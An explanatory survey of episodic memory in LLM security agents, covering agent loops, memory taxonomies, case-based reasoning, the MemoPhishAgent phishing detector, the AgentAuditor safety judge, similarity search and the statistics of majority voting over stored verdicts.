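# Episodic memory of past reasoning in LLM agents that face recurring and novel threats

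## LLM agents, their records and the idea of episodic memory

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in steps, calling software tools and reading their results before it answers or acts. Companies and researchers use such agents to detect attacks on people and computer systems. Some agents keep records of their investigations and consult records of similar cases when a new one arrives. A store of such records is called episodic memory, a term from psychology for the memory of particular past events.

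An agent that checks web pages for phishing, the use of deceptive pages to collect passwords or personal data, might receive a link on Monday to a page offering a free gift card. It reads the text, examines a screenshot, follows a button to a second page that asks for an email password, and judges the page malicious. The next week, a near copy appears at a new address under another shop's logo. Without memory, the agent repeats the same tool calls, and because language models choose their words partly at random, it may reach a different verdict. With a record of Monday's case, it could go straight to the button. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing detector that uses such records and handles about 60,000 high-risk web addresses a week in production.

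### The agent loop and the trajectory

MemoPhishAgent uses a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model first writes a thought, a few sentences on the findings so far and what to find out next. It then chooses an action, usually a call to one of its tools. The tool returns an observation, the program adds it to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes the same cycle in work on detecting malicious AI models.

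Yao and colleagues also define this formally. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t based on its context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A, the tool calls, to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action from L, called a thought, is added to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), but it does not affect the outside world or return an observation. The agent's trajectory on a case is the full sequence of thoughts, tool calls and observations, together with the outcome.

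Trajectories are useful examples to show a model. Yao and colleagues put between one and six hand-written trajectories in the prompt and let the model continue in the same manner, without training it for these tasks. With one or two such examples, the model beat systems trained on thousands of tasks, raising the success rate by 34 percentage points on a text game of household chores and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. The researchers wrote a separate set of examples for each type of task, whereas an agent with episodic memory picks examples for each individual case from its own past.

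An agent that reuses its own past reasoning may copy flawed steps. The researchers read a sample of trajectories on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and found that 6% of the correct ReAct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning. Among the wrong answers, 47% came from faulty reasoning and 23% from searches that returned nothing useful. A correct final answer is therefore only moderate evidence that the steps before it are worth copying.

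### Why the record has to live outside the model

A trajectory is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Sumers, Yao and colleagues call language models "stateless" in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) because the models carry no information from one call to the next. Within a session, the agent program makes up for this by feeding the growing context back to the model at every step. Once the session closes, only the model's weights remain, the numbers fixed by training, and running the model does not change them. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) write this as θ_t = θ_0 in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, meaning that the weights at session t equal the initial weights, however many cases the agent has handled.

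Developers can make an agent's experience last in two ways. They can train the model further on its past cases, which changes the weights, or they can save text and put the relevant part back into the context later. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls the second arrangement external memory, a store that the agent can read from and write to across sessions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes a corresponding distinction by duration, between memory that lasts for a single trajectory and memory that persists across many.

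Xu and colleagues criticize external memory but still call it the right choice for deployment, because people can inspect it and undo its effects. This matters a good deal in security work. An analyst who finds a wrong verdict in the store can delete the entry, whereas getting a model to unlearn one lesson is itself a research problem.

### Four kinds of memory

Sumers and colleagues sort an agent's memory into four kinds in a scheme called CoALA, which has become the standard reference. They drew on Soar, a much older program architecture that borrowed from psychological theories of memory.

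Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current task, such as the address it is inspecting, the text of the page and its thoughts so far. Episodic memory holds experience from earlier tasks, such as Monday's gift-card investigation. Semantic memory holds facts that aren't tied to a particular event, such as which domain a bank uses. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, and in an LLM agent it is stored partly in the weights and partly in the code that runs the loop.

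These categories overlap more than the list suggests. A stored trajectory records an event, but an agent often uses it to retrieve a method. *AI Meets Brain* accordingly describes episodic memory as knowledge of how to do things, which seems closer to what CoALA calls procedural memory. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), by contrast, classifies some representations built from experience as procedural rather than episodic. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) also objects that CoALA distinguishes episodic from semantic memory but gives both the same retention rules. It argues that a fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas an experience should fade unless it develops into a lasting pattern. The difference matters for phishing detection because a bank's real domain may stay valid for years, while a lure used last spring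 may never return.

A working definition of episodic memory for security agents is a store of particular past cases, kept outside the model's weights, that the agent searches when a new case arrives. Each stored case, called an episode, contains a full or condensed trajectory and its verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both successes and failures among the usual contents, with notes on what caused the failures so that the agent can avoid repeating them.

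### How far the psychological analogy goes

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, identify five properties that together distinguish episodic memory in humans and animals. It lasts for the long term, allows explicit reasoning about its contents, forms after a single exposure, concerns one particular instance, and keeps the context of that instance, such as when, where and why the event happened. Of the other kinds of memory, working memory does not last, semantic memory does not keep the particular instance, and procedural memory has only the first property.

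A saved investigation fits most of this well. It lasts beyond the session, the model can read it and reason about it, one case is enough to create it, and it describes only that case. But it tends to fall short on context. Pink and colleagues find that ordinary retrieval systems, which look up passages of text and add them to the prompt, lack contextual relations. Security agents can have the same gap. Chen and colleagues list keywords, tool calls and a verdict as the contents of an episode, but not when or where the link appeared.

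*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), drawing on neuroscience, describes the capacity to re-experience a past event as the central characteristic of human episodic memory. An agent only reads a text about the event, much as it would read about someone else's past.

In the brain, consolidation is the process by which particular memories gradually reshape general knowledge, largely during sleep according to theories of memory. A model that only looks up stored cases does not consolidate them, so adding a thousand cases enlarges the store without changing the model. Xu and colleagues compare the store to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only if the person consults it and the new situation is similar enough to lead them to the right page, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson can apply it anywhere. They also cite a classic finding that physics novices group problems by surface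 features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts group them by the principle involved, such as conservation of energy.

Xu and colleagues take some care not to overstate this criticism. A model with fixed weights can still work out a general rule from the examples in its context and apply it to something new, but it cannot apply the rule when the search fails to retrieve those examples. The practical disagreement is therefore over how often a model given the right examples will do as well as one that has learned the rule in training. Experiments have to settle this separately for each type of attack.

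### Case-based reasoning

Computer scientists had the basic idea long before language models. Case-based reasoning took shape as a field in the 1980s, partly as an alternative to expert systems, programs that ran on rules which specialists had written out by hand. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave it the four-step cycle that people still use:

1. Retrieve the stored cases most similar to the new problem.
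2. Reuse their solutions, adapting them where the problems differ.
3. Revise the proposed solution by testing it.
4. Retain the new problem and its solution as a case for the future.

In *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025) apply the case-based reasoning cycle to language models. They write a case as c = (P, S, O, M), for problem, solution, outcome and metadata such as the time and source. The agent retrieves every case whose problem meets a set threshold of similarity to the new one, and the language model adapts the retrieved solutions. They also review a system by Dannenhauer and colleagues that gives a program-writing model the most similar solved tasks as examples. The model does better with these than with a fixed set of examples or none.

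In the phishing case, the agent retrieves Monday's gift-card page and reuses that episode by going straight to the button. It is less clear what counts as revision. *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* describes the product of revision as a confirmed solution, meaning one that has been tested in the real world or approved by a teacher. A phishing detector seldom has a teacher to check its answers. MemoPhishAgent stores the agent's own verdict in the episode. An outside service checks the pages that the agent calls malicious, but not the phishing pages that it wrongly calls harmless.

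The method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. That is reasonable for medical images or engineering designs, where nobody is trying to make the assumption fail. But a phisher chooses how a page looks, and can make a malicious page resemble a harmless one or make an old trick look new.

### A worked example from NATO

A NATO research group sketched a cyber-defence agent with this kind of memory before LLM agents existed. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, set out a common plan for software that would defend the computers aboard a military vehicle when no human expert is within reach. The plan first appeared in 2018, and the revised release followed in 2019. A companion paper by Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military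 Systems*, explains that the plan includes memory because enemy malware and tactics change quickly, and an agent with fixed knowledge would soon fall behind.

The architecture defines an episode as E_j = ({a_i, e_i}, V_j). Each a_i is an action, each e_i is a percept (what the agent observes), and V_j is a number rating how good the resulting situation is. In one episode, the agent checks its file system and finds an unexpected file, then deletes it and sees that it is gone. It takes no further action and observes traffic between malware and its operators. This episode's value is −0.09. A second episode starts the same way, but the agent plants a decoy password file instead of deleting anything, and later receives an alert from another machine. Its value is −0.57.

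Now suppose that the agent has just taken actions a13 and a76, and wants a plan that will lead to a situation worth at least 0.75. It searches its collection and finds this episode:

a13, a76, a06, a52, V = 0.83

The first two actions match what the agent has just done, and 0.83 is above 0.75, so the agent adopts the rest of the episode as its plan and carries out a06 and then a52. Kott and colleagues describe a second use for the episode. If a separate planning module had already proposed a06 and a52, the agent could look up the episode to predict that the plan would lead to a value of 0.83.

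Theron and colleagues call the illustration highly simplified and note that it leaves out the percepts and has no rule for an imperfect match. Both gaps matter in practice. An agent that compares only actions cannot tell whether a13 and a76 were responses to the same trouble last time. An agent can also match past episodes perfectly on the opening step and still have no plan. If it had just found an unexpected file, it would match both file episodes and learn that deletion had gone less badly than the decoy, but neither value comes near 0.75. The design existed only on paper, and they left its feasibility and its effectiveness against real malware for later evaluation.

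A language model makes the scheme more flexible at these points. It can judge how similar two situations are even when their descriptions share no exact symbols, although similarity then becomes a matter of degree. It can also adapt an old plan instead of copying it.

### Recurring and novel threats

Recurrence is also a matter of degree, ranging from recurring threats to novel ones. A recurring threat is an attack that repeats or closely varies one already in memory, like the gift-card page with its new logo. A novel threat has a surface, method or setting with no adequate counterpart in memory. MemoPhishAgent divides this range into three bands, according to whether none, some or all of the past cases it looks up are similar enough to the new page.

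Whether an attack is recurring or novel depends on what a particular agent's store contains. A lure that has circulated for years is novel to an agent installed this morning. Once the agent has recorded an attack, that attack counts as recurring, even if it was invented yesterday. Many cases fall in between, such as a new page that uses an old method.

### Measuring success

Whether memory helps is a question about error rates, and a few standard measures cover most of them. Suppose an agent has a guardrail, a component that judges incoming requests and can block them. In a month it receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are attack attempts and 900 are harmless. The guardrail flags and refuses 80 of the attacks and 40 of the harmless requests. Of the 20 attacks that get past it, 12 achieve the attacker's goal and 8 fail for other reasons. (All these counts are invented.)

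| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real attacks that the guardrail flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | share of flagged requests that are real attacks | 80 / 120 | 67% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of recall and precision | 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) | 0.73 |
| Attack success rate | share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 12 / 100 | 12% |
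| False refusal rate | share of harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly refuses | 40 / 900 | 4.4% |

Work on phishing mostly reports the first three. The last two are more common for agents that must withstand jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). These two measures need to be reported together, because a guardrail that refused everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero but be useless.

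Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, makes a detector look better than it is when attacks are rare. The guardrail above scores 94%, but one that flagged nothing would score 90%. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were attacks and the guardrail made errors at the same rates, it would flag 8 attacks and 44 harmless requests, and its precision would drop to 15%. This affects comparisons between data sets, which can contain very different shares of attacks. The two public collections that Chen and colleagues use are half phishing, while the one they gathered from social media has 516 phishing addresses out of 2,765. They prioritize recall because an outside service checks whatever their system flags, so a missed attack is worse than a false alarm.

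F1 always lies between precision and recall, which gives a quick check on published results. For their main test on the social-media data, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.9257, a recall of 0.9144 and an F1 of 0.9034, which is lower than both. The precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.920, and averaging over repeated runs would explain only a small fraction of the gap. The discrepancy is small compared with the differences between systems in the same tests, but F1 comparisons from that paper need a margin of one or two percentage points.

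## What is stored, and how a similar past case is found

The designer of an episodic memory has to decide what each episode contains and which key the agent will use to find it. The key can be very different from the content. For example, an agent can file a long investigation under a few words about the page it investigated.

### MemoPhishAgent's episodes

For each page, MemoPhishAgent stores the full sequence of tool calls and the final verdict, malicious or benign. To make the search key, a language model writes a short list of keywords based on the page text and screenshot. Chen and colleagues give "apple login", "invoice pdf" and "wallet connect" as examples. A sentence encoder then turns the keywords into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of similar texts. The system adds the embedding to an index, alongside the tool calls and the verdict.

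Monday's gift-card page might have the key "free gift card, shop reward, email login", which the agent would use to find the tool calls it made that day.

Chen and colleagues use keywords instead of embedding the whole page because raw text contains a lot of redundant material that makes similarity harder to judge. Menus, cookie notices and legal footers can make up most of a page, and two unrelated sites that use the same template may share nearly all of them. Keywords can also capture words that appear only in an image, since the model also receives the screenshot.

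Reducing a page to keywords loses detail. The published prompt, a simplified version of the real one, calls for the keywords that best capture the page's content and does not mention signs of fraud. The key therefore describes the page's topic but gives little indication of whether the page is dangerous.

Chen and colleagues also built a comparison memory that looked up known phishing pages by domain and by full text. It did worse than the episodic memory, but this is weak evidence for keywords in particular, because the comparison memory also held no tool calls and flagged a page as soon as it found a match.

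### Other contents and other keys

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a game-playing agent and takes the opposite approach to keys.

It embeds the raw observation of the current state, cut to 256 tokens, which saves a model call at every move. This suits a game whose program already describes its state in a few lines, but a web page would seldom fit within 256 tokens.

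An agent can also store less than a full record. In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) store dated one-sentence summaries of events, together with facts in the form of subject, relation and object. They designed the system to answer questions about long conversations, such as which of two events came first. A phishing detector with dated episodes could identify a lure that comes back every December. But if the summaries left out the tool calls, the detector would have no old investigation to reuse.

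*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found some kind of long-term memory in 57% of them, while 33% used execution traces or logs. The long-term category includes knowledge bases and examples written by people, so the share of agents that consult their own past cases is probably much smaller.

### Searching by similarity

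To compare two embeddings u and v, most of these systems use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides this by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers.

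When a new page arrives, MemoPhishAgent generates keywords for it, embeds them and finds the k stored episodes with the highest similarity. It then keeps only those with similarity above a threshold, τ, since without it the search would return k episodes even if none were related to the page. The limit of k matters for common lures, which might otherwise match hundreds of episodes.

Suppose that k is 3, τ is 0.7, and the new page has the keywords "gift card reward, claim now, email login". The store holds three cases (all invented):

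| Case | Keywords | Verdict | Similarity | Match at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | free gift card, shop reward, email login | malicious | 0.88 | yes |
| B | gift card balance, store account, sign in | benign | 0.74 | yes |
| C | parcel fee, redelivery, card payment | malicious | 0.63 | no |

The agent retrieves A and B. Because only some of the three neighbours match, MemoPhishAgent would show A and B to the model as examples and continue investigating. With a threshold of 0.6, all three would match, and it would simply return the majority verdict, malicious. That verdict would depend on C, a parcel scam with little connection to gift cards. If C had been a harmless parcel-tracking page, the majority verdict would have been benign. With a threshold of 0.9, nothing would match, and the agent would investigate without past examples.

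Chen and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 and values of k from 3 to 9. Performance changed by at most 20% as the threshold varied, and they describe the system as robust to both settings. But a loss near 20% would be serious for a detector in production.

A threshold that works for one encoder may also be wrong for another. Even the same encoder can give slightly different results on different servers. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) ran one embedding model on two servers and found that the two embeddings of the same text had an average similarity of 0.9947, when it should have been 1. Only one of six measures of search quality differed significantly between the servers, in a test where right and wrong answers had very close scores.

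### How AgentAuditor builds its memory

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses episodic memory to judge whether records of other agents' actions are safe or unsafe. It puts much more work into choosing and describing the cases it stores than MemoPhishAgent does.

A language model reads every record in a collection and writes three short descriptions, one each for the scenario (such as "Code Generation"), the type of risk (such as "Privacy Leak"), and the agent's behaviour (such as "Leaked user email"). An embedding model then produces four embeddings per record, one for the full content and one for each description.

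The system next picks a small set of representative records. It scales each of the four embeddings to length 1, multiplies it by a weight and joins all four into one long list. The cosine similarity of two such lists is a weighted average of the four separate similarities:

(w_c² cos_c + w_s² cos_s + w_r² cos_r + w_b² cos_b) / (w_c² + w_s² + w_r² + w_b²)

Here c, s, r and b stand for content, scenario, risk and behaviour. The weights are squared, so doubling a weight makes its feature count four times as much.

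After compressing the lists, AgentAuditor groups the records with FINCH, a clustering algorithm that links each record to its nearest neighbour and treats every connected set as a group. FINCH then averages each group and repeats the process on the averages, so each round produces fewer, larger groups. AgentAuditor uses the round in which the number of groups is closest to a tenth of the number of records, and keeps the record nearest the centre of each group.

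The system can only approximate its target of a tenth of the records because FINCH offers a limited choice of levels. It kept 24 of 564 records (about 4%) on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records with human safety labels, and 73 of 817 (about 9%) on the security part of ASSEBench, Luo and colleagues' own benchmark.

FINCH never puts a record in a group by itself, so an unusual case joins a larger group and probably will not be chosen to represent it. Luo and colleagues accept this because outliers are less likely to offer general lessons. For a defender it is a drawback, since a rare attack may be missing from memory.

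Finally, the model writes step-by-step reasoning for each representative. The prompt includes the correct label, an instruction to explain it, and the line "Do not question or contradict this label." The model works through the user's request, the agent's thinking, any outside resources and the agent's response, and concludes with that label.

### How AgentAuditor finds a case

To judge a new record, AgentAuditor first finds the eight stored cases with the most similar content. It then reranks these eight by their features, using a second set of weights:

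score = w′_s cos_s + w′_r cos_r + w′_b cos_b

The top three examples go into the prompt with their written reasoning, and the model then judges the new record. There is no similarity threshold, so the model always receives three examples, however little they resemble the new record.

The reranking is partly circular. To compare features, the model must first describe the new record's risk and how the agent failed or stayed safe, which is already close to a verdict. If it misreads the record at this point, it will tend to retrieve cases that fit the misreading.

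### Results and ablations

Luo and colleagues tested ten language models with and without the memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the best result on R-Judge, where its F1 rose from 82.27% without the memory to 96.31% with it. On the security part of ASSEBench, its F1 rose from 67.25% to 93.17%. All ten models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and a current model might score higher without the memory and gain less from it.

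The effect on weaker models was more mixed. Without memory, Llama 3.1 8B called almost every R-Judge record unsafe, so its recall was 99.66% but its accuracy was only 55.32%. With memory, its accuracy rose to 75.35% and its recall fell to 85.91%, so the model gave fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe records. The figures for Qwen 2.5 32B are unreliable. The main results list exactly the same R-Judge scores for it as for QwQ 32B, including an F1 of 95.67%, but the cost analysis lists its F1 as 87.04%.

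The researchers describe the best results as human-level. AgentAuditor reached 96.10% accuracy on the R-Judge benchmark, while individual experts averaged 95.67% on a sample of 50 records. On the safety part of ASSEBench, the experts scored higher, with 94.00% against AgentAuditor's 90.85%.

In the ablations, Luo and colleagues removed or changed one part of the system at a time, using R-Judge and the same Gemini model:

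| Version | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.31% | 96.10% |
| No scenario, risk or behaviour features | 94.34% | 94.13% |
| Cases ranked 4 to 6 in place of the top three | 92.74% | 91.30% |
| Three random stored cases | 85.07% | 82.80% |
| Similar cases without written reasoning | 83.74% | 83.33% |
| Model alone | 82.27% | 81.21% |
| Step-by-step reasoning without stored cases | 81.03% | 77.84% |
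| No clustering | 78.68% | 73.58% |
| All stored cases at once | 76.30% | 71.99% |

Similar cases helped little without the written reasoning, and reasoning without cases made the model slightly worse. Luo and colleagues attribute the second result to the model over-analyzing unlikely risks. Showing the model every stored case was worse than showing it none, so selection matters a great deal. The exact ranking matters less, since the cases ranked 4 to 6 gave about three-quarters of the improvement. The three features added only two percentage points, or about 11 records.

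The choice of which cases to store had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced FINCH with k-means, a standard clustering method, and again kept 24 cases, F1 fell to 88.11%. In a separate test, lengthening the embeddings from 512 numbers to 768 lowered F1 to 94.08%. They chose 512 because it did well on R-Judge, so the 96.3% result is probably somewhat inflated.

The stored cases also came from the same benchmark as the test cases. The researchers excluded the stored cases from scoring, but they were still representative of the test cases. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers built a memory from R-Judge and used it on ASSEBench. F1 on the safety part was 86.36%, compared with 91.59% for a memory from the same benchmark and 61.79% for no memory. On the security part it was 84.55%, compared with 93.17% and 67.25%. About four-fifths of the gain on safety and two-thirds of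 the gain on security remained, which suggests that the model learned a good deal from the form of the reasoning as well as from close matches.

### Recorded steps and reconstructed reasoning

The reasoning that AgentAuditor stores is an explanation that a model wrote after learning the answer, while MemoPhishAgent stores what the agent did before it reached a verdict. Chen and colleagues say their record preserves the entire reasoning trace, but the contents they list do not include the agent's thoughts between tool calls.

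Reconstructed reasoning always reaches the given label, which makes it a clean example to imitate. But a model can usually find a plausible argument for any label, and that argument may leave out the evidence that led a human annotator to choose it. This approach also needs human labels, though only 24 for R-Judge.

A recorded investigation needs no annotator and shows where to look, which helps when the agent still has to gather evidence. But it also includes the agent's detours, and its verdict may be wrong. AgentAuditor doesn't need a record of the search because it judges finished cases, where all the evidence is already available.

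### An earlier score: importance, relevance and freshness

Some earlier agents used more than similarity to choose a memory. *Depending on yourself when you should* (Yan, Zhang and Huang, 2024) presents SecurityBot, an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo that played attacker or defender in a simulated network of 13 computers. For each step, SecurityBot stored the time, the state of the network, the action, whether the action succeeded, and the reward.

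When SecurityBot saved a step, the language model rated its importance from 0 to 10. At each later step, the agent scored every memory by multiplying three numbers:

score = importance × relevance × freshness

Relevance was the cosine similarity between the old and current states of the network, and freshness was 1 divided by the number of steps since the event. The model received the two memories with the highest scores.

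Freshness can dominate this score. A memory from 2 steps ago with importance 5 and relevance 0.6 scores 5 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 1.5. One from 30 steps ago with importance 9 and relevance 0.95 scores 9 × 0.95 × 1/30, or about 0.29, despite being a much better match. Favoring recent memories makes sense in a game where the opponent keeps changing the network and old observations soon go out of date. It would work badly for a phishing detector, because a lure can return almost unchanged after months.

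### What similarity can miss

Two cases can look almost the same but differ in the one fact that decides the outcome. Rashid and Kellis tested this by using two embedding models to search 117,088 competition mathematics problems for equivalents of 500 others. The collection included decoys that kept a problem's wording but changed the mathematics. When a true equivalent was heavily reworded, neither model ever ranked it first, though one model ranked it in the top ten 55% of the time and the other 21%.

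In one example, a decoy that differed from the original only by a reversed inequality sign had a similarity of 0.860. The true equivalent, which used different variable names, scored 0.821 and ranked fourth. A threshold of 0.85 would have accepted the decoy and rejected the equivalent.

Rashid and Kellis also searched 336 agent trajectories from a text game of household tasks. With the best embedding model, the first result was the right kind of task for 75% of the queries. It was the right kind of task with a different object for only 18%, close to the 15% expected by chance. The test counted a trajectory with the same object as a miss even when its procedure was right, so the low figure shows that the search strongly favors shared objects. The search might still find the right procedure if no trajectory had the same object. An agent using this search would easily find an old scam that used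 the same nouns, but might overlook the same trick in a new setting.

A language model can correct part of this by rereading the top ten results and choosing the best. In the household tasks, this recovered 43% to 76% of the cases where a right answer was in the top ten but not first. Other designs change what the search returns. The game-playing agent that uses raw observations as keys fills about half of its eight places with successes and the rest with other outcomes, so that the model can compare them. *Membrane* (2026) indexes its cases by attack strategy instead of surface topic.

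None of this helps if the deciding fact is missing from both the key and the stored case. Luo and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that turns off the air conditioning at the user's request, which is harmless on most days but could burst the pipes in freezing weather. Records of the safe and harmful cases might differ only in the outdoor temperature. MemoPhishAgent takes its keywords from a page's text and screenshot, so a real Apple login page and a careful copy could both produce "apple login". The web address distinguishes the two pages, but it is not part of the key.

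## How a retrieved case changes what the agent does

The agent can use a retrieved case as a verdict to copy, a method of investigation to follow, or a signal of how much care to take. Suppose the agent is checking a new gift-card page and retrieves Monday's episode. It could call the new page malicious because the old one was. It could go straight to the button and judge what it finds there. Or it could investigate as usual, but ask a person to check its answer unless it is very sure.

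### Why a method can carry over where a verdict cannot

A verdict depends on facts about one page, such as where its button leads, and those facts can differ between two pages that look the same. A method only specifies where to look, so the same method can work on both pages. For example, a shop's real gift-card page and a scam that imitates it may both have a button, and following it is a sensible step on both. The agent reaches different verdicts because the buttons lead to different places.

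Carbonell (1983) made a similar argument about problem-solving programs. His first program, ARIES-I, retrieved the solution to a similar old problem and altered it step by step until it fitted the new one. This worked for algebra and route planning, but he judged it unsuitable for tasks such as writing software. Someone who has programmed the sorting method quicksort in Pascal can easily program it again in Lisp, but translating the Pascal code line by line gives a poor Lisp program. The decision to split the list and sort the parts separately carries over to Lisp, but the choice of data structure may not.

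His alternative, derivational analogy, stores each decision together with the reasons for it, the options rejected and the facts it relied on. When the program replays an old solution, it checks the reasons for each step and keeps the step if they still hold. If a fact has changed, it looks for another justification for the same step. Later decisions that don't depend on the change remain usable.

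MemoPhishAgent's episodes record the agent's tool calls but not its reasons for making them. An episode can show that the agent followed a button, but not that it did so because the first page had no form to inspect. The language model has to infer the reason, and may repeat the step in a new case where that reason doesn't apply.

Recent evidence suggests that plans transfer better than answers. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) tested both on tasks such as answering questions about financial documents. A system that reused stored answers for similar questions saved money at lower similarity thresholds but often retrieved the answer to a different question. The paper's system stores a plan with the names and numbers removed, and a small model fills in the details of the new task. Compared with having a large model plan every task, this cut costs by 50.31% and time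 by 27.28% on average, and kept 96.61% of the accuracy.

The small model also scored higher on the financial questions with condensed plans (85.50%) than with full logs of earlier runs (72.00%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the small model's trouble with long, unfiltered logs, so a current model might lose less from using full logs. Nobody wrote these questions to mislead the agent, but a phisher can choose a page for which the old plan is wrong.

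### MemoPhishAgent's three branches

MemoPhishAgent chooses between copying a verdict and following a method by counting how many of the k nearest episodes exceed the similarity threshold. If that number is k′, the rule is:

1. If k′ = 0, investigate in full.
2. If k′ is at least 1 but less than k, put the matching episodes in the prompt as exemplars and call only the tools still needed.
3. If k′ = k, return the majority verdict of the matching episodes.

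In an invented example, a page offers a free gift card from a coffee chain. It has no form, but its "claim now" button leads to a second page that asks for an email password. Here k is 5, and the branch the agent takes depends on what the store contains when the page arrives.

In the detector's first week, nothing in the store is similar enough, so the agent investigates in full. It has five tools. Crawl Content turns the page into readable text and Check Screenshot describes its appearance, but neither gives the agent enough evidence to decide. The agent then calls Extract Targets, which picks out links and redirects worth following, and finds the second page. It examines that page with the other tools but does not extract further links, so the search cannot go on forever. The password form shows that the second page is malicious, so the agent classifies the original page as malicious too,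 following a fixed rule. It does not need the two tools it uses least in practice, Check Image, which examines a single picture more closely, and Intelligent Search, which looks up an unfamiliar site on the web.

Now suppose the page arrives a month later, when two of its five nearest neighbours exceed the threshold. Both are gift-card scams in which the agent found the evidence behind a button. With these cases in the prompt, the agent crawls the page, follows the button and skips the screenshot. It still bases its verdict on a password form it has just seen.

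After six months, all five neighbours exceed the threshold. Four have the verdict "malicious" and one "benign", so the system returns "malicious" without opening the second page. It still has to load the first page and ask a model for keywords to run the search. It would have given the same answer even if the button had led to the coffee chain's real app.

Chen and colleagues write that retrieved memories "should not dominate the agent's reasoning", yet in this last branch the agent decides the case from the stored verdicts alone. This was the most accurate branch in their tests, although it also handles the most familiar pages. Once a match passes the threshold, the rule ignores how close it is. With a threshold of 0.7, five matches at 0.71 lead to a vote, while four at 0.99 and one at 0.69 lead to further investigation.

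### The arithmetic of the vote

The vote is meant to stop one bad record from deciding a case. Suppose that each of five stored verdicts has a probability p of being right for the new page, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.9, this is 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 = 0.991, so the vote is right 99.1% of the time. For p = 0.75, it is right 89.6% of the time. If each verdict is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right just 31.7% of the time. This is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, under which adding independent voters helps when each is better than chance and hurts when each is worse.

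These are averages over all votes, and a close vote deserves less trust than a unanimous one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right when it leads by d votes:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

| Split | Majority right if p = 0.9 | Majority right if p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 90% | 75% |
| 4–1 | 99.9% | 96.4% |
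| 5–0 | 99.998% | 99.6% |

A 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single verdict, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's. Such splits would make up 8% of votes at p = 0.9 and 35% at p = 0.75. MemoPhishAgent returns the majority verdict whatever the margin. It could instead treat a 3–2 split as a partial match and keep investigating, which would add little work if the stored verdicts were mostly right.

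### Five copies of one mistake

All of this depends on errors being independent, and errors on near copies of one page seldom are. Suppose a phishing campaign sends many copies of the coffee page. When the agent checks the first copy, the second page fails to load, so the agent sees no password form and records benign. The next four copies each retrieve the earlier ones as exemplars, and since agents tend to imitate the cases they retrieve, the agent skips the button and records benign each time. When the sixth copy arrives, the vote is 5–0 for benign.

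These five verdicts all derive from one failed page load, so their unanimous vote is less reliable than the table implies. If the first verdict on a campaign is right 90% of the time and the others repeat it, the vote is also right 90% of the time, even though its unanimity makes it look almost certain to be right.

Errors can also overlap only in part. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

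n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. Five votes are worth five independent votes if φ is 0 and one if φ is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. At the same correlation, five votes would be worth about two. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training did not remove the shared errors.

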